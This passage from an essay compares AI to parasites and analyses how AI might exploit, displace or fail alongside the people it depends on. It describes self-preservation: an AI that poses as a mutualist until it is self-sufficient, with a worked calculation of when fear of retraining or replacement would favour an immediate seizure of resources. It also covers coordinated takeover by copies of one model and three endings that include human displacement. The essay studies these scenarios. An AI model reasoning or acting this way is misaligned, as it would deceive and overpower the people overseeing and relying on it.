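Parasites can't foresee running out of hosts, but AI might be able to. An AI that aimed to survive would have good reason to keep people healthy and productive while it secured its own supply of chips, power and repairs. It would look like a mutualist until it no longer needed people. Such foresight would make self-defeating collapse less likely, but not displacement.

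Waiting would also be risky for the AI, because developers regularly replace their models. Suppose that it expected to become self-sufficient in ten years and faced a 10% chance each year that its developers would retire or retrain it. It would have a 35% chance of lasting that long, so it would do better to act immediately if it thought its chance of seizing what it needed was higher than that. It might be more patient if it expected its successors to share its goals.

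Foresight is also of limited use to a system that has to compete. Rankin and colleagues cite the collapse of North Atlantic cod from overfishing as an example of how easily people overuse a shared resource. They add that knowing about a shortage can make it worse, since traders charge more for an endangered species when buyers think it is rare. Competing AI systems could likewise all predict that they were destroying the people they depended on, and continue because the others would outcompete any system that held back.

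People sometimes solve such problems with rules and penalties, and AI systems might do so too. Copies of one model would probably cooperate more easily than rival models from different companies, for the same reason that Hendrycks expects related AIs to help one another. A world with one dominant model may therefore be less prone to accidental collapse than a world with many, but more exposed to a long-planned takeover. This is conjecture, and it depends on the dominant model having long-term goals.

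If Drexler is right that ordinary training gives AI no interest in its own survival, many AI systems may have no selfish reason to look after the people they rely on. A system that sells loans can produce good figures this month and leave its customers poorer for years. Thousands of such systems could together do a great deal of damage, although none of them intended it or did much harm alone.

Short-sighted systems should be easier to stop, because they wouldn't plan to hide the damage or resist being switched off. People, unlike frogs, can notice that they are in decline and work out why. But they also have to agree on what to do, and in the pasture it was already late when the loss became visible.

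### Three endings

If AI did start to ruin the people it relies on, the outcome would depend largely on whether AI became self-sufficient before the society supporting it broke down.

In one ending, the human support AI depends on breaks down first, so AI fails, the harm stops and people recover, as happened in one of Lo and Zhao's simulations. In another, AI fails too late or does damage that outlasts it, and both AI and people are lost. In the third, AI becomes self-sufficient before its support gives way, and people are displaced or, at best, live under a partner that doesn't need them.

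Delay makes the first ending less likely. Suppose that AI shrinks the human population by 5% a year, that its supply chain breaks when half the people are gone, and that existing hardware continues the harm at the same rate for another ten years. The supply chain breaks after about 13 or 14 years, and 30% of the population is left when the harm ends. If AI shrinks the population by 20% a year instead, the supply chain breaks after three years and about 5% are left.

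Both results would be unprecedented catastrophes, but neither would be extinction. Five per cent of today's population is more than 400 million people. A steady decline that stops when AI fails is therefore unlikely to end humanity. Humans and AI are more likely to destroy each other if AI does something sudden or irreversible, such as helping someone to release an engineered disease that would keep spreading after every data centre had shut down.

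People might also adapt before AI destroyed them. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* (2026), which models populations hit by a new disease, reports that extinction is generally more likely when the hosts can't adapt and when a reservoir keeps reintroducing the infection. Human genes change too slowly to keep up with AI. People can learn new habits and pass new laws within a few years, but AI can change even faster.

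No biological evidence bears directly on the third ending, because no parasite has ever built a replacement for its host. How soon AI could run a whole industrial supply chain depends on robots, factories and investment. In this respect, mild exploitation of humans could be more dangerous than severe exploitation, because a slower decline in human welfare would keep the supply chain working and give AI more time to learn to operate it.

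### Whether people would recover

People might not recover even after the harm ended. Among surviving frog species with known population trends, Scheele and colleagues found early signs of recovery in only about a fifth, mostly small increases in single populations. Species that had lost more than 90% of their numbers typically had less than a one in ten chance of recovering. However, the frogs still live with the fungus, so they are a better guide to what would happen if some harmful AI survived than if it all failed.

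A host usually gains when its parasite dies, but if all AI failed, people would lose whatever it had been doing for them, such as planning harvests or supplying hospitals, just when they were weakest. The more heavily people had relied on AI, the more deaths its failure would cause.

A reduced population is also easier to wipe out. McCallum and colleagues note that most extinctions have several causes, and that one may bring a species close to extinction before another kills the rest. A parasite killed the last known Polynesian land snails of the species *Partula turgida* at London Zoo after other causes had eliminated the species in the wild. A bacterium that saiga antelopes normally carry without symptoms has caused mass die-offs that killed up to 60% of the species. A few thousand human survivors on one island would be vulnerable to similar chance events.

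Several hundred million survivors spread across every continent would be much safer. Frog species with large ranges declined less severely than those with small ones, perhaps because parts of their range didn't suit the fungus, and people have a larger range than any frog. But a population that fell to 5% and then grew by 1% a year would need about 300 years to return to its former size. Its knowledge and institutions might recover faster or slower, and some might never return.

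Survivors would also find copies of the AI's weights in storage. If they needed AI to restore power or treat the sick, they would have good reasons to run it again, and the same process could start over.
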